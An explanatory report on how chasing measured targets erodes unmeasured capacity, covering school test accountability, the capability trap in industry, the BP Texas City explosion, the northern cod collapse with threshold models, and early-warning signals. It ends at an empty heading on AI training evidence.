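In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. Schools at risk of the state's lowest rating raised their pupils' scores on the state tests. Those pupils were later more likely to have gone to college and to have finished a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25.

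Deming and colleagues found that, within the same system, pressure to avoid a failing rating helped pupils, but pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall benefit and seriously harmed the lowest-scoring pupils, who later got less education and earned less. Incentives may explain the difference. A school close to failing needs its weak pupils to pass, while a school that wants a distinction may find it easier to keep its weakest pupils out of the results, as Chicago schools could do through special education.

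Klein and colleagues found that scores in this same state system were inflated. Their comparison covered fourth and eighth grade, so the two studies cover different pupils. Still, together they suggest that inflated scores can coexist with real benefits. An official who concluded from the inflation that the whole policy had failed could have been wrong.

National evidence suggests a small average benefit. Mansfield and Slichter (2026), in *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, estimate that a typical system, with high-stakes tests in seven grades, added 0.1 years to pupils' education, equivalent to one pupil in ten staying on for an extra year. The estimated effects on incomes and the skill level of people's jobs were also positive, but in most versions of the analysis they could not be distinguished from zero. The kinds of skill that former pupils used at work did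 not suggest that schools had taught to the test at the expense of other abilities.

City Journal reports on another long follow-up, published in November 2025, of more than 54,000 pupils who entered ninth grade in South Carolina between 2000 and 2005. A failing rating for their school, and the pressure to reform that came with it, reduced the share who were later arrested or imprisoned.

*Understanding High Schools' Effects on Longer-Term Outcomes* (Mbekeani, Papay and colleagues, 2026) compared similar pupils at more and less effective high schools. Pupils at schools at the 80th percentile of effectiveness earned 25 percent more at age 30 than those at the 20th. The schools with the best long-run results tended to be those that most improved both tenth-grade test scores and pupils' plans for college. Scores were therefore a useful guide to later success, though not the only one. The comparison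 depends on how well the researchers matched pupils, since families choose where to live and which schools to use.

Studies of accountability measure the effect of a whole policy, which includes threats, extra help and sometimes extra money as well as teaching to the test. Chalkbeat's *Would more emphasis on high-stakes testing help address America's learning woes?* notes that states spent more on their schools in response to the federal law, so funding probably produced some of the gains in scores. A policy could also do good overall even if its test preparation did harm.

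The long-run studies could also miss damage to the schools themselves. Reback and colleagues found that the federal law made teachers feel less secure in their jobs and lengthened some teachers' hours. If that eventually drove good teachers away, it would harm pupils who arrived later. A study of the first pupils under the policy would capture the benefit of the extra effort but not that harm. This is speculation, but the supply of willing and experienced teachers is more likely to erode slowly than anything the audit tests measured.

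### When teaching to the test does lasting harm

Aiming at a test can help pupils when the test covers something useful that the school was neglecting. The Texas high schools close to failing are the best example, because their pupils' later degrees and earnings did not depend on the format of any state test. Better computation in Chicago may be another, if problem-solving didn't suffer too much as a result.

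Teaching pupils about the test instead of the subject merely inflates their scores. In 1994 only 58 percent of Chicago's eighth-graders answered every question on the Iowa math test, although wrong answers carried no penalty. By 1998 the share was 63 percent. Jacob found that guessing explained only a small part of the rise in scores, but a pupil who guesses instead of leaving questions blank gains marks without knowing any more math. Telling pupils to guess takes very little teaching time, so it mainly harms the officials and parents who rely on the scores.

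Neglecting material does lasting harm only if later learning depends on it and nobody makes up for it in the meantime. Suppose a fourth-grade test contains few questions on fractions, so teachers spend little time on them. The fifth-grade teacher, who also has a test to prepare for, may work around the gap. Scores could then stay good until the pupils reach algebra, where weak fractions make many problems harder. Each year's preparation would hide a loss from an earlier year, as the extra production hours did in the factory that always met its target. Cuts to history and science could cause similar delayed harm if they left older pupils without the background knowledge to understand what they read.

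Neither the audits nor the long-run studies document such a chain from beginning to end. The Air Force Academy results make it plausible, because the teaching that produced the best current grades was not the teaching that best prepared students for later courses. Low-scoring pupils in Texas suffered lasting harm, but not necessarily because of a hidden gap in what they learned. Their schools may instead have given up on them.

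Score inflation and the neglect of untested subjects need different remedies. To prevent inflation, examiners can make their questions harder to predict. Carrell and West mention a proposal to write entirely new questions for every test, which would leave teachers with no old answers to coach. If the questions could come from any of the 500 skills, the best preparation would be to teach all of them. Less predictable math questions would not protect social studies, because they would give teachers no reason to teach history. A district could protect it by setting fixed weekly hours for each subject, much as the factory's owner could stop the production manager from borrowing the maintenance crew.

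## Putting off upkeep to meet targets: industrial and software organizations

Most production managers believe in maintenance and training, but many neglect both when they fall behind on a target. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, use more than a dozen case studies, in industries from oil to semiconductors, to explain why. American companies spent over $100 billion on management consultants and training in 1997, a good part of it on programs to improve how they worked, but few of these programs achieved much. Repenning and Sterman attribute this less to the choice of program than to a cycle they call the capability trap.

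### How the capability trap works

The supporting condition in this cycle is the organization's *capability*. It works like machine condition in the factory model, but it also includes staff skill and the quality of procedures.

Managers who fall short of a target can ask for more work or try to raise capability. Working 20 percent longer each week yields about 20 percent more output, but only while the overtime lasts. Better capability lasts longer, but it takes a few months to build for the machines in a simple workshop and can take several years for complex work such as product development. Asking for overtime is sensible when an order is late.

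Once people run out of spare hours, they skip scheduled maintenance, training and documentation to produce still more. As in the factory, output rises at first, then drops once capability has fallen. Managers respond with more pressure, which takes still more time away from upkeep.

The same cycle can also help a company, since well-kept machines break down less and leave more time for upkeep. Landry and Sterman argue in *The Capability Trap* that the harmful direction is more common because extra production effort automatically takes time from upkeep, while the time saved by better machines goes back into upkeep only if managers decide to put it there. Managers may cut staff or raise the target instead.

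Some companies spiral downward for reasons other than neglected upkeep. An electricity company that loses customers has to spread its fixed costs over those who remain, and if it raises prices to do so, more of them leave. This could ruin a company even if its power lines were well maintained. Showing that a company fell into the capability trap requires evidence that it cut upkeep and that the neglected equipment or skills then got worse.

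### How early success misleads managers

In Morrison's simulation, workers let their production process decline even though they knew its exact condition. Real managers know much less, and Repenning and Sterman argue that the evidence managers can see tends to suggest the wrong cause for a decline.

Suppose a department needs six more productive hours a week from each person. Its managers think people are slacking, so they apply pressure. The staff find two hours by taking shorter breaks and spending less time on the web, and the other four by cutting training and process improvement. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth but can't see where the hours came from, so they conclude that their staff had been wasting six hours each, three times the real amount.

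When capability later falls, the cause is months or years old, so people seem to be slacking again. Staff who fear punishment also hide the shortcuts they take. Managers who discover these shortcuts feel justified in distrusting their workers and add more monitoring, which takes more time. Promotions can make the problem worse, because companies notice people who rescue failing projects and overlook those who prevent failures.

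The main case evidence comes from a US carmaker's electronics division, where Repenning and Sterman interviewed 56 people about two programs under the same general manager. The first aimed to get parts through the plants faster. One product took 18 days to make, but workers were adding something to it for only 0.5 percent of that time. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut its average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one, which freed enough floor space that the division no longer needed two of five planned new plants.

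The second program was supposed to raise product development output by 50 percent in two years, but it largely failed. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, and one manager complained of a "Wild West culture". The engineers said they'd had no time to learn the new tools, because their normal work continued and the company had launched many extra projects in anticipation of the gains.

This fits the theory, since improvements take longer to pay off in product development than on a factory floor. But the researchers chose the two programs for their contrasting results and did most of the interviews after both had ended. Engineers had as much reason to blame the workload as managers had to blame the engineers, and the failed program had fewer records to check their accounts against.

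### Plants that got out of the trap

Du Pont provides better evidence because it allows a comparison between plants. In 1991 the company found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the leaders of the chemical industry, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time.

Repenning and Sterman explain how cutting a chemical plant's maintenance budget can eventually raise its maintenance costs. The plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so budget cuts reduce preventive maintenance. Breakdowns then increase, and managers move mechanics from planned maintenance to repairs, which causes more breakdowns. Emergency repairs need overtime and rushed parts, which raises the total bill.

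Catching up on deferred maintenance raises costs at first, because the plant must pay for prevention while breakdowns continue, and must shut down working machines to service them. A Du Pont team built a simulation of this and turned it into a game, which about 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the team's program by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent, and pumps ran 12 percent longer between failures with each doubling of operating experience. At 23 comparable plants without the program, costs rose by 7 percent, and pumps ran 5 percent longer between failures with each doubling.

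All these plants belonged to one company in the same years, so a change in the chemical market can't easily explain the difference. But nobody assigned the program at random, and plants with more capable managers may have adopted it sooner. Du Pont then cut staff across the company, which limited the program's spread.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the method in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, as managers had expected from playing the game. Pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, but sold it in 1998 for $215 million. The threat of closure may have motivated the staff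 as much as the program did.

### Overload in product development and software

In product development, upkeep includes planning the next product. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, model a firm that launches one product a year. Its developers divide their time between finishing this year's product and working out the concept for next year's. When this year's product has late problems, people are moved off planning to fix them, so next year's product has more flaws and needs even more late fixes. In the simulation, a single year with 20 percent too much work lowers quality temporarily, while 25 percent too much leaves the firm permanently fixing problems at the last minute.

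In the software study that introduced the adaptation trap, Rahmandad and Repenning compared two development organizations whose capabilities diverged despite similar technology and surroundings. Their explanation requires only that managers look for the best workload by trial and error, and that the benefits of a heavier load appear before its costs. It holds even if managers judge their staff correctly and care about more than the next quarter.

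In software, many of the problems caused by rushing appear after release, when customers report bugs and developers have to build the next version on hastily written code. Suppose a team finishes ten features per release and its manager asks for eleven. The team delivers them by testing less. The extra bugs will take as much work to fix as two features, but customers won't report them until two releases later. Having seen the team deliver eleven, the manager asks for twelve in the next release and thirteen in the one after that. The team is already attempting thirteen features when the first extra bugs are reported, and those from the twelve-feature release are still to come.

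The manager could avoid the mistake by waiting two releases before judging each change, but would first have to know how long the delay was.

Because the two organizations are similar, a difference in technology or market is less likely to explain the result. However, two cases can't show how often managers overshoot in this way. Rahmandad and Repenning also built their simulation to explain these organizations, so its fit to them is not an independent test.

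### Why most firms that chase quarterly numbers survive

In *Making the Numbers?*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) ask why more companies don't collapse if cutting long-term investment to meet targets is so harmful. The question challenges a theory that two of them had helped develop. They cite a survey in which 78 percent of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet in most large accounting studies, meeting earnings targets is associated with better performance, and one study found higher later returns at firms that had raised their income by cutting research or overheads. Harold Williams, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned about short-sighted managers as early as 1980, but the country went on to have its longest peacetime expansion.

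Their answer is that cutting investment does little harm while a firm has plenty of capability but can ruin a firm that has too little. In their model, a firm divides a fixed amount of effort between earning revenue now and building capability. Both matter equally for revenue in the simulations, so an even split is best in the long run. A number γ, between 0 and 2, describes how managers respond when revenue falls short. At γ = 0 they ignore the shortfall and protect capability. At γ = 2 they move as much effort into revenue as it takes to close the gap. Leaving aside outside shocks, the share of effort that goes to revenue is

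u = 0.5 × (C*/C)^(γ − 1)

up to a maximum of 1, where C is the firm's capability and C* is its best long-run level.

If γ is below 1, managers respond to a loss of capability by investing more in it, and the firm always recovers. If γ is above 1, they invest less. When γ is 1.5 and capability has dropped to 64 percent of its best level, managers put 62.5 percent of their effort into revenue. The other 37.5 percent can sustain capability at 75 percent of its best level, so the firm recovers. If capability has dropped to 36 percent, they put 83 percent of their effort into revenue. The remaining 17 percent can sustain capability at only 33 percent, so capability keeps falling.

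The threshold between recovery and collapse is about 38 percent in this example. The same equations give a threshold of about 7 percent for γ = 1.25 and about 72 percent for γ = 1.75. A firm whose managers defend revenue a little more aggressively can therefore withstand only much smaller shocks. At γ = 1.5, a simulated firm recovers fully from a temporary 25 percent shock to revenue but collapses after a 30 percent shock. A firm also becomes less able to withstand shocks if its managers put too much effort into revenue in normal times, and if the excess is large enough, the firm declines without any shock.

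If the model is right, studies of real companies would find little harm, for two reasons. First, most firms are probably above the threshold most of the time, where cutting investment in a bad year steadies revenue at almost no long-run cost. Second, firms that fall below it tend to go out of business and drop out of the data. Among the simulated firms with aggressive managers, the survivors are disproportionately those that happened to have long periods of strong demand. These survivors combine smooth revenue with high returns, so other managers might well want to copy them.

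Experience can mislead managers in the same way, because they can't tell from a successful cut how close they are to the threshold. A manager praised for cutting training in one downturn may cut maintenance in the next.

This is a good argument against the claim that chasing short-term targets usually ruins companies. It is weaker evidence that a threshold explains the exceptions, because Rahmandad and colleagues leave empirical tests to later research. Part of the puzzle may have simpler explanations, since some canceled projects deserve to be canceled and well-run firms find it easier to meet their targets. Real managers also sometimes notice the problem and change course, whereas the simulated ones follow the same rule until the collapse.

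### The Texas City refinery explosion

BP acquired the Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On March 23, 2005, workers there were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off.

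The liquid overflowed into a drum with a vent stack that opened to the air, a design from the 1950s. A safer system would have led to a flare, which burns off escaping vapor. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured 180 people.

Total maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. BP then told its refineries to cut fixed costs by a further 25 percent. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City cut nearly that much. Its central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. Before the startup in 2005, managers knew that the tower's level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them.

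By 2004 the refinery was in much the same position as Du Pont in 1991. It spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, but ranked 79th of 82 in the country for equipment availability. Maintenance spending had risen by a third in 2003 and 2004, largely because of breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Managers responded to the comparison by setting a goal to cut maintenance spending by 25 percent.

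Meanwhile the injury rate was improving. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that it was their "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year, but injury rates hardly reflect deaths, because the official US rate leaves them out and BP's version counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

An injury rate mostly measures common accidents such as falls. A company can reduce these with harnesses, seat belts and more careful work, but these measures don't repair gauges or corroded pipes. Explosions are also rare, so a higher risk of one can go years without affecting the injury rate. If a refinery's chance of a major explosion rises from 1 percent a year to 5 percent, it still has a 77 percent chance of going five years without one.

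Other figures gave a better idea of the danger. Hazardous material escaped from equipment at Texas City 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004, according to figures the Chemical Safety Board cites from the Baker Panel, an independent review of safety at BP's US refineries. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups. In 2004, three BP engineers, including the manager responsible for preventing major accidents at Texas City, published an article warning that time off work for injuries was a poor guide to the risk of such accidents.

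BP's bonus plan weighted cost measures at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent, and its only safety measure in 2003–04 was the injury rate. The refinery's completion rate for actions planned to prevent major accidents fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The manager in charge said the decline began when the company removed this rate from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift, though other pressures on the refinery could also have contributed.

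Managers at Texas City also tended to blame workers, as Repenning and Sterman's theory would predict. A 2001 presentation attributed 90 percent of injuries to unsafe acts. In 2004 the refinery recorded 48,000 observations of workers' behavior and introduced a stricter disciplinary policy. These programs may well have prevented injuries, but they did not address the failing equipment.

The cost targets and the injury rate contributed to the disaster in different ways. Meeting the cost targets wore down the equipment and training, and the refinery made a record profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, which fits the definition of erosion. Reducing injuries did not damage the equipment, but the injury rate had always been a poor measure of explosion risk, and it did harm by reassuring people. A BP vice president said senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held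 back because injury rates had improved.

At least some people appear to have been tracking the refinery's condition. An internal study in 2002 included "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", and a plan dated eight days before the explosion included a prediction that someone would probably be killed at the site within 18 months. Some managers may have chosen to save money on upkeep because the consequences might fall on others. Consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the explosion reported that it was more acceptable to save money on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". According to the Baker Panel, the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997.

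These warnings don't show how much the budget cuts contributed to the explosion. The vent stack was unsafe even when new, and the trailers would have been too close to it however well BP had maintained the tower. When the Board presented preliminary findings that blamed the cuts, BP agreed that the accident had been preventable. But a spokesman told the Oil & Gas Journal (*Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*) that the company did not understand the basis for some of the Board's comments. The Board investigated this refinery because it had exploded, so its report can't show how many other refineries made similar cuts without a disaster.

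## How the failure arrives and whether it can be foreseen

The factory in the first model declined slowly enough after its one push for more output that an attentive owner could have changed course. The simulated firms of Rahmandad and colleagues had less room for error, because they could not recover once their capability fell below a threshold. Thresholds are easier to understand in a fishery, where the stock is the fish in the water. One of the best-documented real collapses also happened in a fishery, the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador.

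### A fishery with a threshold

Let N be the size of a fish stock, on a scale where an unfished stock settles at 100, and let H be the yearly catch. The stock changes at the rate

dN/dt = 0.5N(1 − N/100) − H

The first term is natural growth. It is small when there are few fish to breed and when N is near 100, where the fish run short of food. It peaks at 12.5 a year when N = 50, so a catch larger than that cannot be sustained.

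At a catch of 12 a year, growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, 60 and 40. A stock that drops a little below 60 grows by more than 12 and returns to 60. A stock that drops below 40 grows by less than 12 and keeps shrinking, so 40 is the threshold for this catch.

Now suppose the stock is at 60 and the fleet raises its catch to 13.

| Year | Stock | Natural growth per year | Catch per year | Catch as a share of the stock |
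|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12.0 | 13 | 22% |
| 10 | 53 | 12.5 | 13 | 25% |
| 20 | 48 | 12.5 | 13 | 27% |
| 30 | 41 | 12.1 | 13 | 31% |
| 40 | 23 | 8.9 | 13 | 56% |

The catch stays at 13 for about 43 years, and then there are no fish. The stock takes 30 years to lose its first 19 units and only 13 years to lose the other 41. As in the factory with a fixed target, the landings record shows nothing wrong. The sign of trouble is that the fleet has to catch a growing share of the fish.

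A smaller excess produces a longer lag. From the same starting point, a catch of 15 empties the sea in 14 years, while a catch of 12.6 takes about 118. Few people would connect a collapse with a quota set slightly too high a century earlier.

The model also shows hysteresis. If the fleet goes back to a catch of 12 in year 31, the stock is just above 40 and recovers, though very slowly at first. If the fleet waits until year 32, the stock is below 40 and a catch of 12 destroys it, although the same catch was harmless when the stock was at 60. By year 40 the fleet would have to take less than 8.9 to stop the decline.

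Recovery also slows as the catch approaches its limit. After a small disturbance, an unfished stock recovers nearly two-thirds of the way in 2 years. The same recovery takes 3.3 years at a catch of 8, 10 years at a catch of 12 and 22 years at a catch of 12.4.

Real ecosystems may have narrower margins than this, because growth can depend on conditions the equation leaves out. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (2025) compares two versions of a model of people harvesting a natural resource. In the basic version, light harvesting led to a sustainable outcome from any starting point. When the resource's productivity also depended on biodiversity, light harvesting no longer guaranteed a sustainable outcome, and fewer combinations of productivity and harvesting were sustainable.

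### The collapse of northern cod

People had fished northern cod for almost five centuries before the stock collapsed. Foreign factory trawlers arrived in the mid-twentieth century, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and cut the foreign fleets' share, but it also subsidized its own fleet. Catches held between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year from 1982, and in 1992 the government closed the fishery.

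Government scientists judged the size of the stock mainly by the commercial catch rate, which is how much cod boats caught for a given amount of fishing, and by a research vessel's yearly survey. The survey always gave the lower estimate. Baird, Bishop and Murphy report in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that their department's assessors usually settled on a figure midway between the two, and had no justification for giving either source more weight.

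The catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. In 1986 the survey result also jumped. The assessors were willing to believe it because unusually cold water might have made the two previous surveys too low. In 1987 they estimated the 1986 stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, but by 1990 they thought it had been only about 60 percent of that. The revised numbers implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989 under the usual rule. The quota was 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists expected to keep the stock roughly steady for a year.

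Cod behavior helps explain why trawlers could do well in a shrinking stock. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996) sorts the survey's tows by the weight of cod caught. Between 1981 and 1992, tows of under 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 percent of the total, while tows of 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. Tows of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992 and then disappeared. The study attributes this pattern to a small, constant number of dense groups that kept drawing in fish from the thinner areas around them.

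A trawler that could find these groups would catch as much per hour as before. If the groups always held 100,000 tonnes, they would contain a tenth of a stock of 1 million tonnes but half of a stock of 200,000. The same hours of trawling would then remove five times as large a share of the stock. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) describes similar masking worldwide. Fleets made up for ruined coastal stocks by opening new fishing grounds until the mid-1990s, when the new grounds could no longer compensate and the world catch began to fall.

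Catch rates did not hold up for inshore crews, who use fixed gear such as traps and gillnets and so depend on the fish coming to them. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, these fishers reported that their catch rates had fallen by 40 percent with traps and 75 percent with gillnets over the 12 years before the closure. They responded by using finer mesh and larger traps and by leaving nets in the water longer, which kept up landings and killed more small fish. Unreported catches may also have tripled.

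Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, warn against judging a stock by commercial catch rates, which is now the lesson usually drawn from the collapse. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tested it by re-estimating the stock from the survey alone. Using catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The 1989 quota also gives some reason to doubt the lesson, because the scientists had recognized their error by then and the quota was still nearly twice what the usual rule implied.

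The survey was also an imperfect guide. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* reports that cod became concentrated in the south of their range, where figures from the fishery, sonar and the trawl survey all rose while the stock as a whole declined. The study of tow densities found no such shift. Whichever is right, an average from one good area would have misled people about the whole stock.

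Researchers also disagree about the cause. The study of tow densities identifies excessive fishing as the only significant one. Fisheries and Oceans Canada blames both extreme cold and overfishing for the wider collapse of the region's marine life, which included capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat. Its model estimates a natural mortality rate of 2.5 for cod aged five and over around 1992–94, which would leave only about 8 percent of them alive after a year without fishing. Some of these deaths may have been unreported catches, though the model is designed to account for these. In the four-part test for erosion, there is good evidence that fishing wore down the stock, but researchers still dispute how much fishing contributed to the final crash.

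### The stock since the closure

The fisheries department first expected the ban on commercial cod fishing to last two years, according to Schijns and colleagues, but it lasted 32. Smaller inshore fisheries continued for much of that time, and Schijns and colleagues think premature reopenings may have slowed the recovery. But the department estimates that cod deaths from fishing have been low since 2004, and the stock still barely grew between 2016 and 2024.

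One possible reason is that cod breed less successfully when scarce. Schijns and colleagues include this effect by multiplying natural growth by 4N/100 (in the notation used here) whenever the stock is below a quarter of its unfished size. In the model fishery with no fishing, a stock of 5 takes about 9 years to reach 25 with this adjustment, compared with 3.7 years without it.

Alternatively, the sea may have changed. Ecologists usually reserve the term *alternative stable states* for a system that can persist in two different states "under the same external conditions" (*Resilience and Resource Management*). If cod failed to recover because capelin were scarce, they would not fit that definition, since their surroundings had become worse. The cod's recent improvement somewhat favors this explanation, because it came as capelin approached their highest levels since the collapse.

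Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the mass of spawning cod rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 at the start of 2026. It gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone". On June 12, 2026, the Government of Canada announced an increase in the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), a statement from a conservation charity, attributes the healthy label largely to changed benchmarks and denies that there are meaningfully more cod. The first point is serious, because the department itself acknowledges that it has lowered its benchmarks and that this has tended to improve the stock's status by more than the amount of fish would justify. The second point conflicts with the department's estimates, although those have wide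 margins of error.

The data also disagree, as they did in the 1980s. Fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than expected from the larger catches, so the tag data imply fewer deaths from fishing than the catch records and surveys do. Assessors dropped the tag data from 2020 onward to stabilize the model, but they don't yet know why the data conflict. Nobody directly measures the recreational catch.

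The conservation group Oceans North (2026) wanted catches from all sources to stay at 42,867 tonnes and expects them to rise by about 55 percent, to roughly 66,000 tonnes. The department's closest projection, for 64,301 tonnes a year, gives a 44 percent chance of the stock being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5 percent chance of it being back in the Critical Zone.

Neighboring cod stocks have done worse. The stock in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence has been in the Critical Zone since 1990, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) put it at 30 percent of the zone's upper limit in 2025. In November 2026, Fagan reported in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that cod off Newfoundland's south coast were at a record low.

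### How steadiness can make a system fragile

A constant catch suits fishing crews and processing plants, but it creates the threshold in the model fishery. If the fleet takes a fifth of the stock each year instead of a fixed 12, the stock still settles at 60 and the usual catch is still 12, but recovery from a small disturbance takes 3.3 years instead of 10 and the threshold disappears. If a bad year cuts the stock to 35, the fleet takes only 7 while the fish grow by 11.4, so the stock recovers. With a fixed catch of 12, the same bad year would end the fishery. However, the safer rule requires a good estimate of the stock, which Newfoundland lacked in the 1980s.

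Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* that when agencies suppress nature's fluctuations to make it predictable, they usually succeed at first but weaken the system's ability to withstand shocks. Fire suppression is the standard example. Putting out every small fire protects timber for years while dead wood builds up, so a fire that finally escapes control may be much larger.

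In Holling and Meffe's account, success also changes the people involved. The agency turns from research and monitoring to running its controls more cheaply, while businesses come to depend on the steady supply. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation". But the rule doesn't identify which variation is critical and which a manager can safely suppress. A hospital, for example, gains nothing from letting its power supply fluctuate.

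Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, examined the argument in models of a lake receiving too much fertilizer, a harvested wild population, and a rangeland with livestock. In each, reducing year-to-year variation could raise the risk of crossing a threshold. A manager who smooths out the fluctuations also removes signs that the system is weakening. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a model of people foraging in two habitats, has a similar trade-off between steadiness and safety. These are all models, so they show how control can backfire but not how often it does.

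### Early-warning signals

If recovery slows near a threshold, people can in principle detect that they are approaching it without knowing where it is. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) sets out the theory of this effect, called *critical slowing down*, and describes several traces it should leave in ordinary records.

Random events such as a cold spring keep disturbing a fish stock. If the stock recovers quickly, most of the effect is gone by the following year. The slower the recovery, the more these effects pile up, so each year's stock looks more like the last one and the swings get wider. *Autocorrelation* measures this resemblance between successive years, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the model fishery, raising the catch from 0 to 12 raises the autocorrelation from about 0.61 to 0.90. If the random disturbances stay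 the same size, the variance, a measure of how widely the stock fluctuates, becomes five times as large.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested whether warning signals appear before an entire lake's food web reorganizes. Small fish dominated Peter Lake in Michigan. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, until the food web reorganized, and they monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the change was complete.

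A later experiment tested whether people can act on such a warning. Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, slowly fertilized a lake and stopped when its indicators crossed limits they had set in advance. Algae soon declined there, while a large bloom developed in a second lake that they kept fertilizing.

These are unusually good tests because the researchers controlled the cause and had other lakes for comparison. They also suited the theory because the pressure rose gradually, the researchers knew what kind of change to expect, and small lakes respond fast enough to produce a lot of data within a few summers.

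A fishery produces data much more slowly. The Canadian survey series that assessors used for northern cod began in 1978, so they had at most 14 years of data when the fishery closed in 1992. In the model fishery, a recovery takes about 10 years at a catch of 12. A 14-year record would cover little more than one recovery, which is far too little to show that recoveries were getting slower.

Some failures give no such warning. If a regulator raises the catch from 8 to 13 in one step, the stock goes from a safe position to certain decline without spending time near the threshold. A large enough shock can also push a system over a threshold it was not approaching, and the drought years may have done this to Germany's spruce. The theory applies to slow, steady pressure, which is the usual kind in cases of erosion.

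False alarms are the opposite problem. Fluctuations can widen simply because the weather has become more variable. If collapses are rare, even a fairly accurate signal will usually give more false alarms than true ones. For example, if 20 of 1,000 fisheries are nearing collapse, a signal that detects 16 of them but also goes off in a tenth of the healthy ones will produce 114 alarms, 98 of them false.

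Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, identify a bias in much of the supporting evidence. Researchers often look for signals in records of systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold, selected the ones that had collapsed by chance, and found that the standard warning statistics gave false alarms unusually often. A system that collapses by chance has generally had a run of changes in the same direction, which looks like slowing recovery. Controlled experiments like the ones on lakes avoid this bias because the researchers choose the system before they know what will happen to it.

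Early warning signals have performed poorly in broad tests on field data. Burthe and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, examined 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. They counted every case with a warning, an abrupt change in abundance, or both. A rise in variance correctly accompanied an abrupt change in only 9 percent of these cases. Another 53 percent had a warning without a change, and 38 percent had a change without a warning. Autocorrelation did little better, with 13 percent correct.

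O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested older and newer early-warning methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than those that used one, while a machine-learning model did poorly. The results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data.

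Part of the reason may be that few of the abrupt changes in those lakes were critical transitions of the kind the theory describes. The tests therefore don't refute the mathematics, but they are a reason not to rely on the signals in practice, because a manager can't tell from a set of records which kind of change is coming.

A manager could also measure recovery directly by disturbing a small part of the system and timing its return. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* simulates this for harvested landscapes, where recovery always slowed as the harvest approached the level that caused collapse. This test resembles running the factory flat out for a day, and it doesn't require decades of records. But in simulated landscapes with uneven conditions, recovery times also varied a good deal with the place and size of the disturbance, so a manager could not tell much from one slow recovery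 without earlier recovery times from similar places.

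## Controlled evidence from training AI models

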